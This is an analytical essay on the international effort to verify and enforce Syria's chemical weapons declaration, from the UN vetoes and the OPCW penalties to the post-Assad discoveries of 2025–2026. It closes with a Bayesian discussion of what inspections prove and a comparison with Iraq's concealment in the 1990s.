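On 28 February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have imposed sanctions over chemical weapons use. They had also blocked attempts to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court, as Greengarden notes. The threat that had helped bring Syria into the Convention therefore lost much of its force, at least from the UN.

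Russia then ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism by vetoing the renewal of its mandate, arguing that the investigations were flawed. The first veto came on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators published their finding that Syria was responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack, so it can't have been a response to the published evidence. Russia vetoed renewal again, and the mandate ran out in November.

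The OPCW's Executive Council was also divided. Trapp describes two rival drafts that it considered that November, neither of which it adopted. Russia and Iran proposed one, which questioned the investigation of Khan Shaykhun. Colombia, Estonia, Saudi Arabia and the United States proposed the other, which held Syria responsible, concluded that its declaration had been incomplete and set out steps to correct the breach.

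### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

The United States had already acted alone. On 7 April 2017, three days after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, it fired 59 Tomahawk missiles at Shayrat, the airbase from which it believed the attack had come. The Pentagon said the strike had severely damaged or destroyed aircraft and equipment and reduced Syria's ability to deliver chemical weapons. Syrian aircraft were taking off from the base again within hours.

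A year later, on 14 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France responded to the attack on Douma with more than 100 missiles. They aimed 76 at the Barzah research centre. The others hit a chemical weapons store and an equipment store with a command post, both near Homs. Greengarden places both stores in the Him Shinshar complex, which had been the main site for Syria's sarin production equipment.

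The case for force was that it was quick and no other government could veto it. The 2017 strike came three days after the attack that prompted it, and the 2018 strikes came seven days after. But many people considered the strikes illegal, and US senator Tim Kaine called the 2018 operation reckless without a broader strategy. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association said the 2017 strike did not address the continued use of chemical weapons.

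Barzah was a puzzling target because OPCW inspectors had visited it twice in 2017 and found no scheduled chemicals in their samples. Syria had plenty of warning before those visits, so they hardly proved that the site was clean. Seven months after the strike, inspectors at the site found the Schedule 2 chemical that Syria never properly explained. The suspicion may well have been justified, but a missile strike can't confirm a suspicion, and it may destroy evidence that inspectors could have used.

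Paul Walker, an arms control specialist interviewed by Greengarden, asked why governments with enough intelligence to bomb these sites had not requested a challenge inspection of them. One likely reason is that a government can order a strike without giving the OPCW its evidence, and with less risk of a public report that inspectors found nothing.

The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Investigators have not attributed any sarin attack after the 2017 strike to Syria, which fits the theory that the strike made Assad more careful with nerve agents. But they attributed two later chlorine attacks, at Saraqib and Douma, to his forces, so the strike did not stop chemical warfare.

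None of the attacks that investigators have attributed to Syria took place after the 2018 strikes. This is better evidence of deterrence, but the government also had less need of chemical weapons by then, because it had taken Douma and was winning the war. In addition, the investigators have reported on only some of the incidents. In 2021, Masterson judged that attacks had slowed but that Assad had not been "adequately deterred".

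The strikes did not disarm Syria. The Pentagon said it had hit the heart of the chemical weapons programme, but acknowledged that Assad probably kept some ability to attack. Other US officials believed a large quantity of chemicals was stored elsewhere, some of it in schools and apartment buildings.

### Sanctions and prosecutions

Governments could also penalise individuals without the Security Council's permission. On 24 April 2017 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on 271 SSRC staff in response to the Khan Shaykhun attack. In January 2018 France launched a partnership of governments that agreed to collect evidence on chemical attacks and publish the names of people and organisations under sanctions. The partnership had 41 member states by August 2019.

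Sanctions of this kind can make it harder for a weapons programme to buy equipment abroad, and scientists learn from them that their names are known. Sanctions are much less effective against people who have no foreign property and no plans to travel. Masterson found the partnership's efforts "less than decisive", and there is no sign that the sanctions led Syria to declare anything.

Prosecutions needed evidence that would last until a court could use it. The UN General Assembly, where Russia has no veto, had created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) to collect evidence of serious crimes in Syria. The IIIM can't prosecute anyone, but it can pass files to national prosecutors. From 2018 the OPCW's Secretariat had to preserve its findings and share them with the IIIM.

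Suspects in chemical attacks were hard to arrest. In November 2023 French judges issued a warrant for Assad over the Ghouta attack, which took place before Syria joined the Convention, but he remained in power for another year. Criminal cases could do little to stop attacks in the meantime, although they gave investigators a good reason to keep samples and witness statements that might otherwise have seemed useless.

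### The OPCW names attackers

After the Joint Investigative Mechanism ended, no international body had the specific job of naming those behind chemical attacks in Syria. This changed partly because someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Britain then called for the OPCW to take on that job.

At a special session of the Conference on 27 June 2018, the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Secretariat then set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do this. Russia had used its veto to block such work in the UN Security Council, but it had no veto in the Conference and could not stop the decision.

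Opponents argued that the decision effectively amended the Convention and interfered with the Security Council's powers. Trapp considers the decision legally binding but expected it to cause further disputes. The Team would only gather and report information, and member states would still decide what to do about it. Russia and Iran continued to oppose paying for the work. In late 2018 the Conference, which normally seeks consensus, approved the next year's budget by 99 votes to 27.

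The vote restored the ability to name a culprit. However, it also meant that member states could no longer present a united front to Syria, though they were already divided.

### Three demands and 90 days

The Team issued its first report in April 2020, holding the Syrian air force responsible for the three attacks on Ltamenah. On 9 July the Executive Council responded by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, as recorded in Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). It gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

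- declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, including sarin, its precursors and any chlorine meant for attacks, together with the related facilities;
- resolve every outstanding issue in its initial declaration.

Masterson (2020), in *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*, calls this the OPCW's most formal finding of a violation since the Convention took effect. The Council asked for little more than Syria already owed as a member, but the first demand required Assad's government to admit to attacks it denied. The third would have been difficult even for a willing government, since the issues had been accumulating for six years.

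The deadline passed on 7 October (Zanders, *Pursuing Syria to the fullest extent of the CWC*, 2020). A week later, Arias reported to all member states that Syria had not met any of the demands (OPCW, *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2*, 2020). The Council had also ordered inspections at two sites that the Team had linked to the attacks. In May 2026, according to the OPCW, the Secretariat was still waiting for conditions safe enough to carry them out.

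### The suspension of April 2021

Under Article XII of the Convention, the Conference may restrict the "rights and privileges" of a member that ignores the Council's request to correct a breach. The Conference can also recommend collective measures to other governments, but it can't expel a member, as Syria Direct points out. This limit is sensible because Syria's membership gave inspectors their legal right to be there. Masterson warned against penalties severe enough to drive a state out of the Convention.

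France, with the support of 46 countries, proposed suspending some of Syria's rights. The European Union argued in a statement published by the OPCW that Syria's refusal "cannot and must not remain unanswered". The Investigation and Identification Team blamed Syria for the chlorine attack on Saraqib in its second report, published on 12 April 2021, shortly before the vote.

The Conference adopted the proposal on 21 April by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia, China, Iran and Syria were among those that voted against it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights* reports that 136 of the 193 member states took part. Abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds majority, so the proposal won 85% of the votes that counted. If abstentions had counted, it would have needed 91 votes and failed.

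The OPCW decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) took away Syria's vote in both the Conference and the Council. It also barred Syria from running for a Council seat and from serving as an officer of either body or of the smaller bodies under them. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it kept all its duties. Its rights were to be restored once the Director-General reported that it had met all three of the 2020 demands. The Council restored them in July 2026, before Syria had met all three.

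Britain called the suspension a "vital step" for the Convention's credibility, according to Oman Observer's *Syria stripped of rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. TASS reported that Syria's representative, Rania Al Rifai, told the Conference that the decision was based on false reports and would encourage terrorists.

Quinn and Masterson (2021) note in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that the OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before it suspended Syria's. The suspension mattered as a formal condemnation, since Syria could no longer help to judge its own case. But it put little pressure on Syria, because a government that had accepted the risk of air strikes was unlikely to give up hidden weapons to recover one vote among 193. Al-Bab reported that Syria became less cooperative afterwards.

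### Seven years from doubt to penalty

The OPCW took seven years to move from its first formal effort to test the declaration to its first penalty:

| Date | Step | Time since April 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2014 | Üzümcü announces that he will send experts to test the declaration | – |
| 11 November 2016 | After the first findings against Syria, the Council orders inspections at two SSRC sites | 2 years 7 months |
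| November 2017 | The Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate ends | 3 years 7 months |
| 27 June 2018 | The Conference tells the Secretariat to identify attackers | 4 years 2 months |
| 8 April 2020 | The Investigation and Identification Team issues its first report | 6 years |
| 9 July 2020 | The Council gives Syria 90 days | 6 years 3 months |
| 21 April 2021 | The Conference suspends Syria's rights | 7 years |

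Disagreement over who was allowed to name the attacker delayed the response much more than the Convention's penalty procedure did. Almost two and a half years passed between the Joint Investigative Mechanism's last report and the Team's first. Member states then took just over a year to set a deadline, let it expire and vote.

The Council could have set a deadline as early as November 2016, when it already had findings that Syrian forces had carried out three attacks. It instead chose additional inspections, which were easier to agree on and produced useful samples. The seven other attacks that investigators have attributed to the Syrian government had either just taken place or were still to come.

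## Correcting the declaration after Assad, 2025–2026

Syria's obligations did not change when Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. The country still owed the OPCW a complete declaration and still had no vote there, but its new government wanted the weapons found. Raed al-Saleh, the emergencies minister, spoke for Syria at the OPCW's annual Conference in November 2026. *Al-Saleh* (Attal, 2026) quotes a post in which he recalled once attending the Conference's side events with the White Helmets to speak for victims of chemical attacks.

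### Access

On 8 February 2025 Arias met Syria's new leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, in Damascus. Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025) reports that the OPCW expected the information exchanged there to lead to "tangible results". According to Abdulghany, Syria also accepted the mandates of all the OPCW's teams, including the Investigation and Identification Team, which Assad's government had refused to meet.

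OPCW inspectors returned to Syria in March 2025. On that trip and another in April, they visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus, including key SSRC facilities, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). In June, Syria and the OPCW agreed on legal immunities for the organisation's staff, and rotating teams were in the country continuously from 23 October.

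In OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a decision of 8 October, the Executive Council credited the new government with giving "unfettered access to sites and personnel" and issuing visas quickly. Four years earlier, Syria had stalled the consultations by refusing one visa. The Council also dropped the requirement to inspect Barzah and Jamrayah twice a year and left the Secretariat to inspect them when it saw a reason to.

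Even with this access, the work was slow. The OPCW reported that its teams had visited more than 20 locations by late May 2026. Syria had declared 26, and the Secretariat had information about more than 100 others, so the teams had visited roughly one in six. At that pace, visiting them all would take about seven years.

*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, gave a higher figure, 32 visits. The two counts could both be correct if inspectors went to some locations more than once.

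### Documents and witnesses

On 15 January 2026 the new authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in Damascus. Three more followed on 4 March, containing over 7,500 pages, which the Secretariat scanned and returned.

Olabi put the total at more than 60,000 pages by June. This is plausible, since 37 boxes as full as the three from March would hold over 90,000 pages. It is unclear whether these are the records that Assad's officials said they could not produce.

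Production logs and delivery notes could be more useful than another round of site visits, because inspectors could use them to check Syria's earlier claims about what it had made and used. But someone first has to read, translate and compare tens of thousands of pages. In March 2026 the OPCW reported that it had begun a comprehensive reassessment of the programme, with a full inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions.

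The Secretariat also held several rounds of interviews with former chemical weapons experts. They no longer have to fear Assad's security services, but they still have reason to keep quiet because Syria has arrested people for working on the programme. A chemist who explains how he filled bombs may incriminate himself.

### Agent in buried barrels

Inspectors had collected 19 samples by May 2026. The most important came from buried barrels that had deteriorated. Samples taken in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. In January 2026 a team took four more samples from the barrels' contents, and laboratories found a second agent.

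The OPCW did not name the two agents in its May report or say how much the barrels held. Their presence in buried barrels is strong evidence of past production or storage, but it does not show that Assad's government had kept a usable stockpile. The barrels could have been a hidden reserve or a crude way to dispose of waste.

Laboratory work also took time. The Secretariat shared the first results with Syria about five months after taking the samples, and the second results four months after. Meanwhile, the number of visited locations that Syria might have to declare rose. Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) records at least two in March, and by May the OPCW had raised the figure to at least four.

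### The bombs and rockets of May 2026

The largest find came from an area that inspectors had wanted to reach for months. In January, the UN told the Security Council that the OPCW might visit several high-priority locations near Latakia, according to Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*. A team set out in early May for undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central areas.

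While that team was still at work, the OPCW reported the discovery of dozens of undeclared munitions "such as aerial bombs and rockets", thousands of pages of documents, and chemicals and related equipment that it was still analysing. It did not say what models the munitions were, who had made them or whether any were filled.

On 4 June the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. She called the finds a "momentous discovery", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW's May report does not compare the bombs with those used in the attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, although Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* says it matched them. In September the US representative identified the weapons as M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets,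 according to a United Nations transcript.

The US representative also said the munitions were empty, and Syria declared "empty chemical munitions" in June. None of these accounts mentions a filled one. An empty bomb still counts as a chemical weapon, and a government with hidden precursors could fill it.

The chemicals are harder to identify. Syria's new leaders had found "raw materials" as well as munitions, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). In June Syria declared what Nakamitsu called "a newly discovered chemical used in the production of nerve agents", which she did not name. That description would fit either DF, the main sarin precursor, or hexamine. DF would be much stronger evidence of a hidden nerve agent programme, because hexamine has many ordinary uses.

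Denmark told the Security Council in September that the Syrian military had found more precursors and other materials since June. Inspectors still had to verify this account.

### What the finds confirm

The SNHR (2026), a Syrian human rights group, argues that the May finds gave material confirmation of what the Secretariat had long suspected. That is true of the general charge that Syria hid weapons. The evidence on the more specific suspicions is uneven:

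| Earlier suspicion | Evidence since Assad's fall | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Syria left weapons and facilities out of its declaration | Dozens of undeclared munitions and another production facility | How much more it left out |
| Syria did not destroy or convert all its M4000 bombs | Intact, empty M4000s | What happened to the rest of about 2,000 bombs |
| Syria could still make sarin after 2014 | A chemical used to produce nerve agents | Which chemical, how much, and when Syria acquired it |
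| Syria worked on agents it had not declared | Two agents in buried barrels | Whether Syria had already declared these two |
| Several hundred tonnes of agents and precursors are unaccounted for | Little public evidence about quantities | Where nearly all of it went |

The intact M4000 bombs provide the clearest answer, because they disprove Syria's claim to have destroyed or converted them all. They also strengthen the case that a Syrian warplane dropped M4000s on Ltamenah in 2017, since they show that Syria still had some.

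Russia's suggestion that the finds might have belonged to armed groups is unconvincing for these bombs. Syria designed the M4000 for its own air force, and the armed groups had no warplanes to drop it from. A group could have captured some of the bombs, but only if Syria had kept them.

The Volcano rockets found among the undeclared weapons left in Syria are weaker evidence about the Ghouta attack of August 2013. They make it less likely that rebels fired the rockets used in the attack, as the old government claimed, but they don't identify the unit that did.

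In September 2026 governments were still citing 19 open issues, the same number as when Assad fell. The Secretariat had not closed any in 21 months of cooperation. Finding a few dozen bombs can prove that a declaration was false, but it does not show what happened to thousands of others. The new government can give inspectors access to storage sites, but it may not know who removed the contents ten years earlier.

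Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today in May that he did not believe Syria could ever produce "a 100-percent accurate declaration". This is more believable than a promise to account for everything would have been. He partly blamed Israeli air strikes and the conflict in the region. The Council had already pointed to missing documents and to how few people in the new administration knew anything about the programme.

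### The amendment of June 2026

Only Syria can amend its declaration, so a weapon that has been found remains undeclared until Syria adds it. On 15 June, Syria added one production facility, the nerve agent chemical, the empty munitions and two storage facilities, at al-Qutayfah and Homs. This brought the number of declared production facilities to 28, including the 27 whose destruction the OPCW had verified by 2018.

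According to Nakamitsu, Syria was keeping the newly discovered materials in the two declared storage facilities, so their declaration does not mean that inspectors had found two of Assad's secret depots. Gathering the weapons in known places lets inspectors count and seal them, and makes theft less likely.

On 9 July the Executive Council approved an inspection agreement for each storage facility and a detailed plan for verifying the destruction of Category 3 weapons at al-Qutayfah. It also restored Syria's voting rights that day.

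Newsday reported that the destruction plan for al-Qutayfah covered materials for making a nerve agent. Nakamitsu and Abdulghany both describe it as covering Category 3 weapons, which include unfilled munitions. Their account is more likely to be right, since a plan for Category 3 weapons would not cover nerve agent precursors. Destroying those would require a separate and probably more complicated plan.

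### Destroying the first bombs

In August an OPCW team checked the weapons against Syria's new declaration and found that they matched. The inspectors then verified the "irreversible destruction" of 42 aerial bombs. The bombs were destroyed mechanically and were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014. If all 42 came from the roughly 2,000 bombs that Syria claimed to have converted, they were about 2% of that total.

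In October 2025 the Council had also allowed Syria to use "expedited on-site destruction" for weapons too dangerous to store or move. Syria must still declare the weapons, agree on destruction and verification plans with the Secretariat, and preserve evidence of the weapons' use. But Syria and the Secretariat can go ahead without waiting for the Council, as long as they notify it promptly.

This arrangement makes sense for something like a leaking barrel, which might not last until the Council's next meeting. Russia called it a dangerous precedent, although the Council had written that it set no precedent. The 42 bombs were not a test of the procedure, because the Council had already approved the plan to destroy them.

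Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias as Director-General, addressed the Conference on 24 November 2026. She spoke of "important progress" in Syria and cited the 42 bombs destroyed in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Nakamitsu had given the Security Council the same total in early September.

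The day before Dallafior spoke, al-Saleh announced that Syria had destroyed its "first chemical missile" under OPCW verification. *Al-Saleh accueille favorablement la destruction du 1er missile chimique du régime déchu* (Shatta, 2026) reports that al-Saleh watched the operation. He held up a small piece of plastic bearing the missile's code.

The missile's destruction was probably part of the August operation. Al-Saleh spoke of the first destruction, which Nakamitsu had dated to August, and he may have used "missile" loosely for a bomb. But the United States had said in September that inspectors were also in Syria to verify the destruction of Volcano rockets, so he may have meant one of those. Attal's report of the speech gives no date for the operation, and it is unsafe to add the missile to the count of 42 bombs.

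### The missing cylinders

Syria's government has cooperated since Assad's fall, but evidence has still gone missing. Inspectors visited the Aleppo area from 27 to 29 January 2026 to look into possible undeclared parts of the programme. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location there that the Secretariat already knew about. The Syrian army opened an investigation and gave the OPCW preliminary findings, but the investigation was still unfinished in late May.

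In September China referred to the "unauthorized destruction" of steel cylinders suspected of being chemical weapons and urged Syria to keep unrelated officials away from such material. China almost certainly meant the Aleppo cylinders, and its wording suggests that someone had destroyed them without permission rather than stolen them.

Destruction would be less alarming than theft, but it would leave inspectors with much the same problem they had in 2019, when an officer under Assad sent munition remains to a smelter. Inspectors could no longer test the contents or trace the markings. The new government opened an investigation and told the OPCW what it had found so far, which is a good reason to trust its intentions, but not yet a reason to trust its control over its sites.

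The Secretariat wrote to Syria in December 2025 about the need to leave declared and suspected locations undisturbed. Because there are more than 100 suspected locations, this means guarding many places that inspectors may not reach for years.

### Air strikes and evacuation

Israel began bombing suspected chemical weapons sites soon after Assad fell. Its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the aim was to keep chemical weapons and long-range missiles from falling "into the hands of radicals". That fear was reasonable in December 2024, when the Syrian army had just collapsed and nobody could be sure who was guarding its depots.

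But air strikes are a poor way to disarm a country whose arsenal nobody has counted. If a bomb destroys an undeclared store, inspectors may never learn what it held, and the material balance would list the contents as destroyed without anyone having measured them. Turkey also warned that strikes could release hazardous materials near civilians and destroy evidence needed to establish who carried out past attacks.

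Syria complained about Israeli attacks through Qatar, which represented its interests at the OPCW. *OPCW Executive Council Convenes Special Session on Israeli Attacks in Syria* (2025), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the meeting that followed in July 2025. Olabi told the Security Council in September 2026 that Israeli attacks had at times stopped the work completely. The case for the strikes became much weaker once Syria let inspectors in, because a government that knew of a suspicious building could report it to the OPCW.

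The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 17 March OPCW staff left Syria because security was worsening. Their departure again interrupted work in the country until the early May deployment, although staff in The Hague continued reading documents. The sites near Latakia had been on the list since January, so the war may have delayed the discovery of the bombs by several weeks.

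### Paying for the search

By May 2026, 34 governments and the European Union had given or pledged €64.3 million to the OPCW's trust fund for its Syria missions. The organisation had €15.8 million available for that year's work. It estimated that it needed another €1 million for 2026 and €12.5 million for 2027.

Governments gave conflicting accounts of the shortfall in September. The United States said the fund now covered expected costs for 2026 and 2027. Somalia, speaking for three African members of the Security Council, urged governments to meet requirements of 9.1 million for 2026 and 11.3 million for 2027. These statements may be compatible if Somalia was quoting the total cost rather than the shortfall.

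Syria's own lack of equipment and trained people may be the more serious problem, because the Convention requires Syria to find, secure, declare and destroy the weapons. In November 2025 the Secretariat circulated a list of what Syria lacked, including protective equipment, the means to store and transport chemicals, and the expertise to handle them safely. Six months later the Secretariat was still waiting for Syria's written comments.

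Several governments now help Syria directly through the Breath of Freedom Task Force, which Syria leads. Britain told the Security Council that it had committed nearly $9.5 million to Syrian-led destruction work, about twice what it had given the OPCW's fund since Assad's fall. Russia objects that the task force operates outside the OPCW and has no mandate to identify or destroy anything. But the Council had asked member states to provide this kind of help, and the OPCW still has to verify what Syria destroys.

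### Arrests and evidence for trials

Syrian authorities detained 18 suspects in 2026 over their alleged roles in the chemical weapons programme. Reuters reported that they included high-level military, political and technical officials. In September, Olabi said Syria was preparing the first court hearing. Syria has also asked to join the partnership against impunity that France launched in 2018.

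These cases could answer questions that investigators never settled, such as who ordered the Ltamenah attacks, because a prosecutor with the archives and the officers in custody has a better chance of answering them.

The need for evidence can conflict with the need to destroy the weapons. An intact M4000 would let specialists compare a real bomb with the fragments from Ltamenah, and its markings might help trace it to a factory or a unit. Once workers crush it, only the measurements, photographs and samples remain. Abdulghany therefore argues that destruction plans must include documenting the sites, taking samples and keeping an unbroken record of who has handled each item.

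The Council required Syria and the Secretariat to take account of evidence when choosing how to destroy weapons. The piece of plastic that al-Saleh showed the Conference, for example, carries an identifying code and may be useful in court, but only if someone has recorded where it came from and who has held it since.

### Restoring Syria's rights with 19 issues open

Under the 2021 suspension, Syria had to meet all three of the Council's July 2020 demands, including resolving every outstanding issue, before it could regain its rights. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none of them.

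Member states had already created another way to lift the suspension. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which the Conference adopted on 28 November, let the Executive Council decide the matter "taking into account any progress made". Qatar drafted the decision to restore Syria's rights, and 66 other states co-sponsored it (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). The Council adopted it by consensus on 9 July 2026.

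Supporters of restoring Syria's voting rights had different aims. Britain called the decision "an important step, not the end of the task", while Russia welcomed it and wanted the outstanding issues settled quickly so the whole file could be closed. According to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, member states justified the decision by "a significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall.

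There was a good case for relaxing the condition. The government whose conduct had led to the suspension was gone, and its successor was opening sites, handing over documents and declaring what inspectors found. If Katoub is right that a fully accurate declaration is impossible, the old condition might have kept Syria suspended forever, however well it behaved. Restoring its vote also did not weaken inspections, since Syria still has to declare and destroy its weapons and address the open issues.

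The decision's main weakness is its new test, "any progress made", which has no minimum, so a single box of documents could in principle have been enough. The test also left governments to decide how much progress was sufficient, whereas the old condition depended on a report from the Director-General. Some governments had diplomatic reasons to be generous. France, for example, co-sponsored the decision, and its president had visited Syria that same week.

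Another member that loses its rights could also ask for the same treatment. The Conference wrote that its decision "does not create any precedent", but a future government could still cite Syria and promise to cooperate, and it might be the same government that hid its country's weapons.

On balance the Council was right to restore Syria's rights, because the progress was substantial and the people who had used the weapons were out of power. But the test did not need to be so vague. The Conference could have dropped only the demand to resolve every issue, which may be impossible, and required Syria to show that it had searched for the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and declared whatever it found. An honest government could have met this requirement, and it would have been harder to fake with a few boxes of documents.

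## How much a verified declaration proves

In October 2013 inspectors found that Syria's declared weapons matched its list, but Syria was hiding other bombs. A government that hides some weapons has good reason to describe the rest truthfully, so its inspection report can look much the same as an honest government's.

Basic probability theory shows how much a good report should reassure us. It also helps explain the opposite mistake of treating every gap in a country's records as a hidden weapon, as US intelligence agencies did over Iraq in 2002.

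### What passing an inspection changes

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It requires a starting probability, called the prior, and figures for how often the evidence would appear if the suspicion were true and if it were false.

Suppose 1,000 governments have each declared a chemical arsenal and 300 of them kept some weapons back, so the prior probability that any one of them has a hidden stock is 30%. Inspectors then visit the declared sites. Honest governments pass 98% of the time, and their failures come from clerical errors, such as counting a facility twice. Governments with a hidden stock pass 95% of the time, because a stray sample or delivery note sometimes reveals the stock. All these figures are illustrative.

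| | Hidden stock | No hidden stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Pass the inspection | 285 | 686 | 971 |
| Fail the inspection | 15 | 14 | 29 |

Of the 971 governments that pass, 285 have a hidden stock, which is about 29%. Bayes' rule does the same sum with probabilities, where "P(hidden | pass)" means the probability of a hidden stock given that the government passed:

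P(hidden | pass) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.971 ≈ 0.29

So passing an inspection lowers the probability of hidden stocks only from 30% to 29%, because governments that hide stocks pass almost as often as honest ones. If both passed equally often, the result would give no information about hidden stocks, however thoroughly inspectors checked the declared sites.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. Someone who began with a 5% suspicion would still be at about 5% after the inspection, and someone who began at 80% would still be at about 80%. This may be one reason governments that trusted Assad and those that didn't could read the same inspection reports for years without getting closer to agreement.

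Repeating the inspection helps little, because the repeats aren't independent tests. Inspectors are no more likely to see a bomb in a tunnel on the other side of the country on the tenth visit than on the first. Even if the tests were independent, ten passes in a row would only bring the 30% down to 24%.

Real inspections raise further doubts. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) applies this kind of reasoning to an inspection between two fictitious countries, in which the host supplies the measuring devices and might have tampered with them. The inspectors can test some of the devices, but that test can also be wrong. Any trick that helps a cheat pass brings its pass rate closer to that of an honest state, which makes a pass less informative.

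Inspecting declared sites is still useful. Whatever else the Syrian government had, inspectors established that about 1,300 tonnes of its declared chemicals no longer existed.

### Searching undeclared sites

Inspectors can learn much more about hidden weapons by visiting sites the government did not list. Suppose they suspect 100 sites, about the number of additional sites Newsday gives for Syria, and five of them hold weapons. The inspectors visit 20 of the 100 sites at random and always recognise weapons when they see them.

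Because 80 of the 100 sites go unvisited, the first weapons site has an 80 in 100 chance of escaping. If it does, 79 unvisited places remain among the other 99 sites, so the next one has a 79 in 99 chance. Continuing in this way for all five gives the probability that the inspectors find nothing:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

Inspecting these 20 sites is a much better test than visiting the declared depots again. After a government passes the first inspection, the chance of a hidden stock is 29%. If inspectors then find nothing at the 20 sites, it falls to about 12%, assuming any hidden stock would be spread over five of the 100 sites.

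The assumptions matter a great deal, as a few variations show:

| Situation | Chance of finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 20 random visits, weapons at 5 of 100 sites | 32% |
| 40 random visits | 7% |
| 20 visits, after correct intelligence narrows the list to 50 sites | 7% |
| 20 visits, with only a 50% chance of noticing the weapons at a site | 59% |
| 20 visits, with all the weapons at one site | 80% |
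| 20 visits, after wrong intelligence points to 50 empty sites | 100% |

Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, told the Security Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors, according to a CNN transcript (2003). In this example, halving the list of sites works about as well as doubling the number of visits. But good information can also reveal a site that was not on the list.

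Nuclear inspectors also need information from outside a state's declaration. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that tips from intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable in helping the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) identify possible undeclared facilities. In Syria, UN Geneva (2026) reported that documents and access provided by the new government made the 2026 finds possible.

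Tips can also be wrong. In *Briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) described one that led inspectors to documents on uranium enrichment in a private home, and others that led to sites with nothing illegal. Visiting those sites still let the inspectors rule out particular claims.

A government can also move its weapons between inspections. Suppose it has a single stock and moves it to a random one of 100 sites after each visit. Inspectors who made 100 random visits would still have a 37% chance of missing it. If the stock stayed in place, they would be certain to find it by visiting each site once. Short notice and watching the roads both make it harder to move weapons undetected. In Iraq, the inspectors considered using vehicle checkpoints, helicopters and drones to watch the roads.

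Even a perfect search of all 100 sites would not show whether there was a 101st that nobody suspected. In the UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999), experts who had reviewed eight years of inspections in Iraq repeated a warning that "some uncertainty is inevitable" when inspectors try to prove that a country has no easily concealed objects. They added that how much uncertainty to accept is a policy judgement.

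The IAEA's reports reflect this limit. The agency reports that a country has no undeclared nuclear facilities only if the country has accepted both its standard inspection agreement and an optional Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more ways to find and investigate suspect sites.

### Iraq's hidden programmes, 1991–1995

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would check the declarations and supervise the destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq declared chemical weapons and missiles but denied having biological or nuclear weapons programmes, according to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a report by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM.

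Both denials were false. An account published by the Federation of American Scientists describes how Iraq hid uranium enrichment equipment before the IAEA's first inspection. The inspectors uncovered important parts of the nuclear programme within months, partly because a government told them where to look.

The biological programme took four years to expose. Iraq presented its main production plant, Al Hakam, as a civilian factory, though it had made more than 27,000 litres of biological warfare agents within two years. By early 1995 inspectors had overwhelming evidence of the programme, and in July Iraq admitted making the agents but denied putting them into weapons. The next month Hussein Kamal, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment and handed over boxes of documents from his chicken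 farm.

The documents showed that Iraq had badly misled the inspectors about all its programmes. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) acknowledges that the commission had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council, because it had generally accepted Iraq's declarations at face value. The inspectors had given far too much weight to the fact that a declaration passed their checks.

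Yet by 1999 the inspectors had supervised or certified the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and over 600 tonnes of agent. As in Syria, they verified the destruction of a large quantity of weapons without knowing the size of the original arsenal.

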